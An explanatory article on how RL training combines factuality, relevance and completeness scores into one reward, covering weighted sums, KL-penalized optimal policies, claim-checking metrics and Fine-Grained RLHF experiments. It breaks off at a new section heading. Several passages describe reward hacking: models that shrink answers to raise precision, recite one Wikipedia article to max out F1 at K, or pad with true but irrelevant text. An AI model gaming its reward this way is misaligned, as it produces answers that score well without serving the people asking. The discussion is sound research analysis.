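# Combining factuality, relevance and completeness rewards when training language models: weighted sums, thresholds and other nonlinear rules

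## Training a language model on several scores at once

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. It gets most of its knowledge from predicting text in very large collections. Developers then adjust it further, and one of their main tools is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a grader gives the answer a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Grading is straightforward for a sum in arithmetic, where the answer is right or wrong, but an answer to an open question can contain falsehoods, drift away from the question, or leave out most of what the question asks for. Researchers have built separate graders for these failings, but the training algorithm takes a single number per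 answer, so someone has to choose a function, the combination rule, that turns the scores into one reward. This rule determines which answers training favours when no answer is good at everything.

### How a reward changes a model

The usual name for the model under training is the policy: given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the loop that most of these methods share. Developers take a prompt from a training set and let the policy sample an answer, or several. A reward function scores each one. In the early systems this function was itself a model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers; it can equally be a program that checks a result. An optimizer then moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ by a small step, and the loop starts again with fresh answers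 from the changed policy. The step has this shape:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make answer $y$ more likely. The multiplier $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the reward of $y$ is than that of comparable answers. Its sign determines whether the step makes $y$ more or less likely, and its size sets the length of the step. The scores have to be reduced to one number because of this multiplier. Three separate scores would give three multipliers and three steps, often in conflicting directions. Since the model can only take one step, the scores end up weighed against each other, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. Some methods give rewards during an answer, for instance after each sentence, but each token still ends up with one number.

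The reward is a stand-in for what people want from an answer, and training that pushes on it for long enough tends to turn up answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting model:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward $r$. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from that copy's, by averaging the logarithm of their ratio over the policy's own answers. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 where the starting model gave it 0.1, that token adds $\beta \log 4$, or about 1.39$\beta$, to the penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps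 the model closer to where it began, which leaves it less room to pursue reward. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common, and that many developers who train reasoning models on checkable problems switch it off. Without the penalty, a badly chosen combination rule can presumably do more damage.

Two algorithms are common in the literature on factual answers. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates the advantage using a second network, the value model, which predicts future reward. PPO stops pushing a token's probability in the intended direction once it has moved by more than a set proportion.

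Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value model, typically a network about the same size as the policy. Instead, it samples a group of answers to the same prompt (Shao and colleagues used 64) and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The policy moves towards the first answer and away from the last, and the two in the middle contribute nothing. Adding ten points to all four rewards would leave the advantages unchanged, because only differences within the group matter. Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort combined rewards, depending on where in the calculation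 the scores are combined. They have to be combined at some point, because without a rule for doing so, a list of scores such as (0.2, 1, 1) is neither higher nor lower than (1, 0.2, 1).

### Factuality, relevance and completeness

Factuality is the degree to which the statements in an answer are true. Relevance is how closely the answer keeps to the question, and completeness is how fully it supplies what the question asks for. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses roughly the same categories but names them by error: irrelevance, repetition or incoherence; incorrect or unverifiable facts; and incomplete information. When a paper scores irrelevance, lower is better, so the score must be reversed before it can be combined with the others.

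The three scores also apply to different lengths of text. Wu and colleagues had annotators mark irrelevance clause by clause and falsehood sentence by sentence, but judge incompleteness only for the whole answer. This makes sense because a missing fact doesn't belong to any particular clause or sentence.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports an answer from early training runs that was factual and detailed but low in relevance and completeness. Asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The reader still learns almost nothing about Wildes. Giving many true details is therefore different from being complete, although several of the metrics below use one as a proxy for the other.

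The opposite case is a correct one-line answer to a broad question. If someone asks what caused the First World War and the model mentions only the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, the answer is true and relevant but incomplete, and only the completeness score would penalize it.

"I don't know" is harder to score. It arguably addresses the question, but it supplies no information, so its completeness is zero. Its factuality has no obvious value, because it contains no statements to check. Researchers handle such answers by convention, and their conventions differ. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) leaves them out of the average. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), a study that retrained five published methods and compared them on one benchmark, gives zero precision to any response without claims. Under that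 convention, a model that mostly wrote a word or two had a precision of 0.101 on one set of instructions; leaving out the empty answers would have raised it to 0.781. KnowRL, one of the five methods, goes further and rewards the model for abstaining: a correct answer earns +2, an admission of ignorance +1 and a wrong answer −1. The choice of convention affects training because it determines whether a model risks a lower score by abstaining.

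Scoring methods differ in whether they check relevance before truth, which affects whether a true statement about another subject earns credit. The annotators who worked for Min and colleagues could label a fact as irrelevant and skip the truth check. Irrelevant facts then seem to have counted against the score. For ChatGPT, 50.0% of the total was supported and 14.2% consisted of abstentions, and dividing 50.0 by the remaining 85.8 gives the published 58.3%. Wu and colleagues likewise told annotators not to check a passage for truth once they had marked it irrelevant. The automatic metrics that followed mostly dropped the relevance step, so a supported claim that does not address the question (a filler claim) earns the same credit as any other.

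### Classifiers, judges and claim checkers

Training requires scores for far more answers than people can read, so three kinds of automatic grader score the answers instead.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate model on human labels for each kind of error. Tested against new human labels, the relevance classifier was right about 69.6% of the time and the factuality classifier 77.8%. The completeness model, which judged which of two answers left out less, was right 70.9% of the time. These accuracies are modest, but a model trained on people's overall preferences between answers reached only 57.2% on its own task, so asking about one kind of error at a time seems to help. Most of the relevance classifier's mistakes that the researchers inspected involved background information, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to include it.

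A judge model is a general language model instructed to grade answers. It can score an answer, check it against a rubric (a list of criteria, often written for one prompt), or compare two answers. Chen and colleagues had the judge compare each new answer with one from a reference model and return 1 if the new answer was better and 0 otherwise. They used the judge only for relevance and general quality. They considered judges unfit to assess facts in long answers, because a judge is itself a language model and can be wrong about the same things as the model it grades.

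Claim checkers measure factuality by splitting an answer into short statements and looking for evidence on each. Min and colleagues used this method in FActScore, which they tested on biographies with Wikipedia as the source. They scored individual facts rather than whole sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. An answer's score is the share of its atomic facts that the source supports. People did the checking first, at about $4 per biography, and an automatic version then came within two percentage points of their results. The definition assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies meet these conditions fairly well. Equal weighting is a weakness in almost any other domain,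 because a wrong dose in a medical answer would lower the score no more than a wrong middle name.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei et al., 2024), extended the method beyond biographies and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It extracts claims, rewrites vague references ("his films") so that each claim stands alone, and checks whether each claim is relevant enough to verify. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that this relevance check also discarded verifiable claims. They also criticized both SAFE and FActScore for extracting claims from everything, including jokes, opinions and personal anecdotes. The extraction could also split one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims (it is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best such museums, it is one of the best in the world), so that one sentence counted four times.

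VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state in enough detail to look up. It reads the neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns and uses each claim as a search query. A language model then labels the claim supported or unsupported, based on up to ten search results. Human raters who compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. Later work has often used the same design with different components. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs it with GPT-5 as the checker.

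A claim can be unsupported without being false. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, 176 were supported, nine were contradicted, and the evidence was inconclusive for the other 135. Amatya and colleagues checked 300 of VeriScore's verdicts by hand. Where their two human annotators agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for every method that gave long answers. A model trained on such a score will lose reward for true statements that the search missed, probably most often when the subject is obscure.

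Scoring speed is a practical limit on this kind of training. Chen and colleagues report that the original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. At that speed, a GRPO group of 64 answers would take over two hours per prompt if the checks ran one after another. They cut the time per answer to under five seconds by running extraction, search and verification in parallel. *VeriFastScore* (2025) also starts from VeriScore and aims for a faster metric.

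### Precision, recall at K, and F1 at K

Once a claim checker has done its work, an answer comes down to two counts: it makes $T$ claims, of which $S$ are supported. Precision is the share of supported claims:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

FActScore measures only precision, and Min and colleagues themselves pointed out that a model may score higher by abstaining often or writing fewer facts. This is a bigger problem when precision is used as a reward, because training will push the model to exploit this. An answer with only one correct fact has the same perfect precision as one with fifty correct facts and no errors, but as Chen and colleagues observe, the first is far easier to produce.

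Shortening an answer can raise its expected precision because a model knows some things better than others. If every claim had the same chance of being right, expected precision would be the same at any length. But suppose an answer has five claims with chances of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Stating all five gives an expected precision of 0.75. Dropping the least certain claim raises it to 0.81, and keeping only the first raises it to 0.95, but the expected number of correct claims falls from 3.75 to 0.95. Real answers also vary in reliability from claim to claim. Min and colleagues found that facts late in a biography were wrong markedly more often than early ones.

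Amatya and colleagues saw this process reach its end point. One of the methods they retrained, FAITH, learns from short reference answers, and the resulting model wrote biographies with an average of 0.6 claims, of which an average of 0.4 were supported. It had the highest precision of all the models on that task, 0.374 against 0.351 for the model without the extra training, but its biographies contained too little information to be useful.

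To counter this, SAFE's designers added a second quantity, and VeriScore took it over. Recall in the ordinary sense would be the share of all relevant facts that the answer contains, but for an open question nobody has the full list. Recall at K replaces the list with a budget, a number of supported claims that counts as enough:

$$R_K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

F1 at K is the harmonic mean of the two, and zero if no claim is supported:

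$$F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

An answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75. With $K = 30$, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 at K is 0.6. An answer with one claim, which is correct, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.033 and an F1 at K of about 0.06. The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.52 for the one-claim answer, not far below 0.63 for the longer one. F1 is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so the one-claim answer gains very little from its perfect precision.

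The choice of $K$ affects the results considerably. SAFE's designers based it on the answer lengths that people prefer, while Song and colleagues used the median claim count of all the models under test, calculated separately for each kind of task. Huang and Chen, in *FactAlign* (2024), set it at 100 and added a line to each prompt asking for as many details and examples as possible. *HalluLens* (2025) gives figures for an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 at $K = 64$ and 66.4 at $K = 178$. In the same figures, Claude 3 Haiku has the highest precision of any model, 92.8, but its F1 at 64 is only 73.5, about what an answer with that precision and 39 supported claims would get. A developer who uses F1 at K as a reward is therefore also choosing how long the answers should be.

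Recall at K counts supported claims regardless of their topic. *Only Say What You Know* treats it as a measure of helpfulness, including completeness, but this works only if the claims are relevant to the question. Chen and colleagues describe the extreme case, a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. If the article is accurate and long enough, precision, recall at K and F1 at K are all 1. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without producing the answers it was meant to favour. Preventing it requires a separate relevance score, but that score works against completeness, because extra material that might fill a gap might also be irrelevant.

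### Four answers to one question

In a hypothetical example of this conflict, someone asks a language model what causes the tides and why some are higher than others. The model samples four answers, and three graders score each one between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Content | Factuality | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Covers both parts of the question, but attributes the tides to the Moon's magnetism, and most of its other claims rest on that | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
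| B | Contains a full and correct explanation, inside a much longer true account of lunar craters and the Apollo landings | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | Explains most of it properly, with a few wrong figures, a digression and a gap | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | States correctly that the Moon's gravity is the main cause, and stops | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

In this table, completeness means that the answer addresses every part of the question, even if it does so incorrectly. Recall at K counts only supported claims, so using it would lower A's score a second time for the same mistake.

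None of the four is at least as good as another on all three scores, so we can't pick a winner from the table alone. A is probably the worst for an unsuspecting reader, because nothing in it warns them about the magnetism, even though two of its three scores are perfect. B has everything the reader needs, but they have to search for it. D's flaws matter little if the reader can ask a follow-up question, but a good deal otherwise. C has no serious fault but no top score. It would probably be best for a student revising the night before an exam, though an editor who has to print the text as it stands might reject it for its wrong figures and choose D.

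## The weighted sum and what its weights mean

The simplest way to turn priorities such as the student's or the editor's into numbers is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$r(x,y) = w_F\,s_F(x,y) + w_R\,s_R(x,y) + w_C\,s_C(x,y)$$

Here $s_F$, $s_R$ and $s_C$ are the scores for factuality, relevance and completeness, and the weights $w_F$, $w_R$ and $w_C$ are positive numbers that the developer picks before training. With equal weights of one third, answers A, B and D each score (1 + 1 + 0.2)/3, or 0.733, and C scores 0.70. Answer A, which attributes the tides to the Moon's magnetism, therefore ties for first place with two answers that contain no errors.

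### Weights as exchange rates

The ratio of two weights determines how much one score must rise to make up for a fall in the other. If an answer loses one unit of factuality, its reward falls by $w_F$, and its relevance has to rise by $w_F/w_R$ units to restore the reward. Suppose the developer raises the factuality weight to 0.5 and sets the other two at 0.25. An answer can then make up for a drop of 0.1 in factuality by gaining 0.2 in relevance. The rewards become 0.6 for A, 0.7 for C, and 0.8 for B and D. Doubling the weight of factuality relative to the other two has moved A from joint first to last. C still isn't first, and no other choice of positive weights would put it there.

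A weighted sum allows compensation, meaning that a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another, and it does so at the same rate everywhere. A gain of 0.1 in relevance adds the same amount to the reward whether the answer is entirely true or full of falsehoods, and whether its relevance was low or high to begin with. Economists call goods that people will trade at a constant rate perfect substitutes. Few pairs of goods fit that description exactly, and truth and relevance probably don't either, but the approximation may be good enough if the answers being compared are fairly similar.

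Multiplying all three weights by the same number keeps their ratios the same, so the ranking of the answers does not change, but it strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty. Doubling every weight has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$.

### Weights depend on units

The meaning of a weight depends on the unit of the score it multiplies. Suppose the developer in the tides example keeps the equal weights but switches to a relevance grader that marks out of 10 instead of out of 1. The relevance scores become 10, 2, 7 and 10. A and D now earn 3.73, C earns 2.80, and B, which was joint first, comes last with 1.33. Although the stated weights are still equal, the change has the same effect as making the relevance weight ten times as large as the others. Adding the same constant to every relevance score would not change the ranking, because it would shift all the totals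 equally.

A score's influence on the sum depends on its spread as well as its scale. If all the answers to a prompt have factuality scores between 0.90 and 0.95 while their relevance scores run from 0.2 to 1, factuality can change the ranking only when two answers are almost equally relevant. A developer who looked only at the weights would overestimate factuality's influence. Standardizing each score before adding is one remedy, but the exchange rate between scores then depends on which answers were used to standardize them, and in GRPO these may be a single small group.

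### Early weighted sums in text generation

Researchers were adding up rewards for text well before the current generation of chatbots. In *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) trained a model to summarize chest X-ray reports, using a reward that added two scores. The first, ROUGE-L, measures how much wording a summary shares with a radiologist's summary. The second measures the share of listed findings, such as pneumonia, on which the two summaries agree. Overlap alone is a poor guide to accuracy. In one of their examples, a summary that wrongly denied a collapsed lung scored 0.77 for overlap, while a correct one scored 0.44.

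On reports from Stanford's hospital, training on overlap alone produced a ROUGE-L of 49.5 and a factual F1 of 63.2, while training on factual accuracy alone produced 48.0 and 65.9. The weighted sum scored between them on both measures, at 49.3 and 64.5. The model had scored 46.6 and 55.9 before any of this training, so although each reward raised its own measure most, it also improved the other.

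Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, used a weighted sum of four scores to train a chatbot to stay consistent with a short personal profile. The weights were 0.40 for consistency with the profile, 0.16 for closeness to the previous message, and 0.22 each for fluency and lack of repetition. When they trained on consistency alone, a chatbot whose profile mentioned a liking for hunting responded to a greeting by repeating the word "hunting". The combined reward prevented this. Human judges found 52.7% of the resulting responses consistent with the profile, up from 43.7% before reinforcement learning, and contradictions fell from 17.7% to 14.0%.

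In some cases, though, the trained chatbot contradicted its profile where the earlier version had been consistent. Mesgar and colleagues suggest that the consistency grader may have made mistakes, or that high scores for topic and fluency may have outweighed a low one for consistency, which would be an ordinary case of compensation.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The weighted sum determines how answers rank, but how often a trained model gives each of them also depends on the KL penalty. For a single prompt, this problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. With the prompt left out of the notation, the task is to choose a probability $\pi(y)$ for every answer so as to solve

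$$\max_\pi \;\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$$

The constraint says that the probabilities add up to one, and a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ brings it into the objective. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

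The terms $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every answer, so they collect into a constant, which leaves $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta + \text{constant}$. Taking exponentials gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of about 0.07 doubles an answer's probability relative to another's.

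No other policy does as well. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows this by rewriting the whole objective as

$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

The second term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the first term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so training with the penalty pushes the policy towards $\pi^*$. This result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and notes that physicists call the same distribution the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

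Developers can't calculate $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. They instead train a network to approximate $\pi^*$, and the network may end up far from it. The formula is best read as the target of training, showing what a reward would favour if training succeeded.

### Why adding rewards multiplies probabilities

The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. When $r$ is a weighted sum, the formula therefore splits into one factor per score:

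$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \cdot\; e^{w_F s_F/\beta} \cdot e^{w_R s_R/\beta} \cdot e^{w_C s_C/\beta}$$

For the tides example, take equal weights of one third, $\beta = 0.1$, and a starting model that gives each of the four answers a probability of 25%. A score of 1 then contributes a factor of $e^{3.33}$, or about 28.0, a score of 0.7 contributes 10.3, and a score of 0.2 contributes 1.95.

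| Answer | Factuality factor | Relevance factor | Completeness factor | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.95 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 1,530 | 27% |
| B | 28.0 | 1.95 | 28.0 | 1,530 | 27% |
| C | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 1,097 | 19% |
| D | 28.0 | 28.0 | 1.95 | 1,530 | 27% |

The small gap between 0.70 and 0.733 has reduced C's probability by about a quarter. A weaker penalty would reduce it further. C ends up with only 1.2% at $\beta = 0.01$, compared with 24% at $\beta = 1$. The other three have equal rewards, so training preserves their starting odds relative to one another at any value of $\beta$. If the starting model had given A 70% and the others 10% each, training with $\beta = 0.1$ would leave A at 72%. With equal starting probabilities, raising the factuality weight to 0.5 and lowering the other two to 0.25 would cut A to about 5% and give B and D 40% each.

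Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, express the same result in terms of complete policies. Let $\pi^*_i$ be the best policy for score $i$ alone, with the same $\beta$, and let $W$ be the sum of the weights. The best policy for the weighted sum is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1-W}\;\prod_i \pi^*_i(y \mid x)^{\,w_i}$$

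If the weights add up to one, the starting model drops out of the formula, leaving a weighted geometric mean of the single-score policies, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This gives quite different results from training three specialist models and picking one at random for each question. In the tides example, a specialist in factuality would give B and D 49% each, C 2.4%, and A almost nothing. The other two specialists would have the same pattern with the answers swapped. Each specialist gives C 2.4%, so picking one at random would produce C only 2.4% of the time. The geometric mean gives C its 19% because no specialist gives C a probability as low as the one the factuality specialist gives A.

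A single bad score can't rule out an answer, even though the factors are multiplied. With these weights and this $\beta$, the lowest possible score contributes a factor of 1 and the highest a factor of 28, so total falsehood divides an answer's odds by at most 28. A perfect score elsewhere can fully offset that. Multiplying the scores themselves, before they enter the exponential, would be a different rule, under which a score of zero makes the whole reward zero.

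Liu and colleagues also observed what happens as the effective $\beta$ shrinks, using a model they had trained to summarize arguments on both sides of a question without inventing anything. Reducing the penalty moderately made the model invent less, but reducing it further made the model copy the arguments word for word and become incoherent. Choosing good ratios between the weights is therefore not enough, because the same ratios can produce a useful model at one penalty strength and a broken one at another.

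### Fine-Grained RLHF

Wu and colleagues ran the classic experiment with a weighted sum of all three scores, using a method they called Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained T5-large, a small model by present standards. Every question came with Wikipedia passages containing the information needed to answer it, which made the task easier than answering from memory. The questions were ambiguous and came from an existing dataset, and a good answer was about 65 words long. The researchers named their version of the dataset QA-Feedback and divided it into 3,853 training, 500 development and 948 test examples.

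They first trained the model to imitate 1,000 human-written answers. The model then answered the remaining training questions, and paid annotators marked the errors in its answers. Three quarters of the answers left something out. The annotators agreed on the relevance of 83% of clauses, the factual accuracy of 92% of sentences and the completeness of 85% of answers. They used these labels to train the three reward models described earlier.

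For the reinforcement learning itself, Wu and colleagues used PPO and paid out each reward as soon as the model had written the relevant stretch of text. The reward for token $t$ was

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T^k_j)\; w_k\, s_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}$$

The index $k$ runs over the three reward models, and $j$ runs over the segments that model $k$ scores, which are clauses for relevance, sentences for factuality and the whole answer for completeness. $T^k_j$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$, so the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. The last term is the KL penalty for the token $a_t$, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The relevance model scored a good clause +1 and a bad one −1, and the factuality model scored sentences the same way. The completeness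 model gave the whole answer a single score.

Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight at 0.5, searched over values from 0 to 0.5 for the relevance and completeness weights, and chose 0.3 for each, which let all three rewards rise during training.

The importance of each reward depends on its units as well as its weight, though the weights alone suggest that factuality mattered most. Correcting a false sentence raised its reward from −0.5 to +0.5, a gain of 1.0, while making an irrelevant clause relevant gained 0.6. Fixing two irrelevant clauses in a sentence therefore gained 1.2, more than correcting a false sentence. The completeness weight is harder to interpret, because that reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of answers and its output has no natural unit.

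Grader errors also change the relative value of the rewards. If a grader that gives +1 or −1 is right with probability $p$, and errs equally often in both directions, the average reward for a good segment is $2p - 1$. This is 0.39 for the relevance model, which is 69.6% accurate, and 0.56 for the factuality model, which is 77.8% accurate. On these assumptions, fixing a clause raised the reward by about 0.24 on average and fixing a sentence raised it by about 0.56, so the less accurate relevance model lost a larger share of its nominal weight.

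### How people judged the results

The annotators compared answers to 200 test questions. The model trained on the weighted sum made fewer factual errors than a model trained with ordinary RLHF, which used a single reward model trained on people's overall preferences between answers. The weighted-sum model's answers also contained less irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. Annotators found them more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Compared with the starting model's answers, they were more complete in 23.0% of cases and less complete in 11.5%.

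The overall comparison was closer, with annotators preferring the weighted-sum model in 30.5% of cases and its rival in 24.5%, and calling 45% a tie. That is 61 wins to 49, a margin that could easily be chance. The result is still respectable because the rival had trained on this kind of overall preference. Relevance hardly improved over the starting model. The share of clauses that passed the relevance reward model was 51.3% both before and after training, while the share of sentences that passed for factuality rose from 74.9% to 81.6%.

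The comparison can't show that adding up the scores caused the gains, because the two methods also differed in what the annotators judged and how often the model received a reward. One method gave a reward after every clause or sentence, while the other gave one only at the end.

### Changing one weight, and removing one reward

A second experiment tests the effect of the weights more directly. Wu and colleagues trained the model three times with different relevance weights, keeping the weights for factuality and completeness at 0.5 and 0.3. In the table below, relevance is the share of clauses that the relevance reward model passed, factuality is the share of sentences that the factuality reward model passed, and completeness is the average output of the completeness reward model. Length appears to be in tokens.

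| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

Lowering the relevance weight reduced relevance and made the answers longer and more complete. It also raised factuality by ten percentage points, even though the factuality weight stayed the same. According to Wu and colleagues, a high relevance weight discouraged the model from drawing on the passages for background and pushed it towards short, direct answers, where it made most of its factual errors. With a low weight it copied more from the passages, and copied sentences are usually correct. Part of the gain may also be dilution. If one of an answer's three sentences is false, 67% of them are correct, and adding a correct copied sentence raises that to 75% without fixing the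 error.

The effect on length follows fairly directly from the rewards. Suppose the model adds a sentence that is true but irrelevant. If we ignore completeness, discounting and the KL penalty, the sentence adds 0.5 to the reward for being true and subtracts the relevance weight once for each clause. At a weight of 0.4, only a one-clause sentence raises the reward, by 0.1. At 0.3, a one-clause sentence adds 0.2, but a two-clause sentence still lowers the reward. At 0.2, even a two-clause sentence adds 0.1, so the model can raise its reward with a good deal of padding.

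In a third experiment, Wu and colleagues removed one reward at a time and measured the results on the development set:

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
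| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, average length rose to 179 tokens, close to the limit of 200, as the model copied large parts of the passages. When asked what it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, the cruise ship that sank off Italy, the model described the salvage at length and stated the total cost of the disaster twice. Without the factuality reward, it answered in one sentence and presented the total cost of the disaster as the cost of raising the ship. The completeness reward made less difference, perhaps because the factuality reward already favoured longer answers by rewarding each true sentence.

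The two tables together show that slightly reducing a reward's weight can have the opposite effect to removing the reward. Cutting the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.2 raised factuality from 0.816 to 0.860, but removing the relevance reward altogether lowered it from 0.825 to 0.771. The two pairs of figures come from different sets of questions, but the full model's scores on them are close enough that the reversal is probably real.

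### Rewards that compete

Relevance and completeness traded off against each other during training. Relevance rose for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and then recovered. Factuality rose throughout, and the three eventually reached a balance. Wu and colleagues compare relevance with precision and completeness with recall. Writing fewer clauses makes irrelevant ones less likely but omissions more likely. On the project's website, they describe the rewards as both complementing and competing with each other, which fits the ablation, where factuality was highest when all three rewards were used.

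These results are good evidence that weights steer behaviour. With small changes to one weight, Wu and colleagues produced models whose answers differed in length by nearly half, and 24 of the 30 sets of answers they read followed the expected pattern. The results are weaker evidence that relevance and completeness must conflict. The relevance model's mistakes were mostly about background information, the material that separates a complete answer from a padded one, so a more accurate model might have penalised the longer answers less. A more capable policy might also have found answers that were both more relevant and more complete. Wu and colleagues tested no nonlinear alternative, so the study doesn't show whether the weighted sum was the right rule.

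### The case for the weighted sum

The weighted sum is easy to build and inspect. Three scores need only three weights, and a developer can see why one answer beat another by checking how much each score contributed. It also adds little training time. Wu and colleagues found that using three reward models instead of one lengthened training by roughly 1%, although graders that search the web for evidence would add far more under any rule.

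A second benefit is that the weighted sum rewards every improvement. Early in training, all the answers to a hard question may have factuality scores between 0.1 and 0.3. An answer at 0.3 gets a higher reward than an equally relevant and complete one at 0.1, so training moves the policy towards it. If the rule gave zero reward to answers with factuality below 0.5, all these answers would get zero, their advantages would also be zero, and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

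Sums also make it easy to reward parts of an answer separately. Wu and colleagues could reward a true sentence as soon as it ended because its contribution did not depend on anything the model wrote later. If they had multiplied factuality by completeness, they could not have known the sentence's value until the answer was finished. Rewarding each part immediately seems to help the model learn which part of its text earned the reward. On a separate task, where the only aim was to avoid toxic language, they found that scoring each sentence reduced toxicity in fewer training steps than scoring the whole text at once.

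Finally, a weighted sum handles random grading errors well. If each score is right on average, so is the weighted sum, which isn't true of every rule. Suppose an answer deserves 0.7 on all three dimensions, and each grader adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.15. The equal-weight average of the three scores is still 0.7 in the long run, and its standard deviation is only $0.15/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.09, because the errors partly cancel. The lowest of the three scores averages only about 0.57, because at least one score is usually too low.

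The errors cancel only if the graders make different mistakes. If one judge model supplies all three scores, a fluent style might raise all of them together, and adding them up would not remove the error. Even with independent graders, summing helps more with measuring overall quality than with detecting any single fault. A fall of 0.3 in factuality is twice the standard deviation of the factuality grader's error, but it lowers the equal-weight sum by only 0.1, barely more than the standard deviation of the sum's error. For a developer mainly concerned with catching falsehoods, the sum is therefore a noisier signal than the factuality score alone.

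## What a weighted sum cannot express

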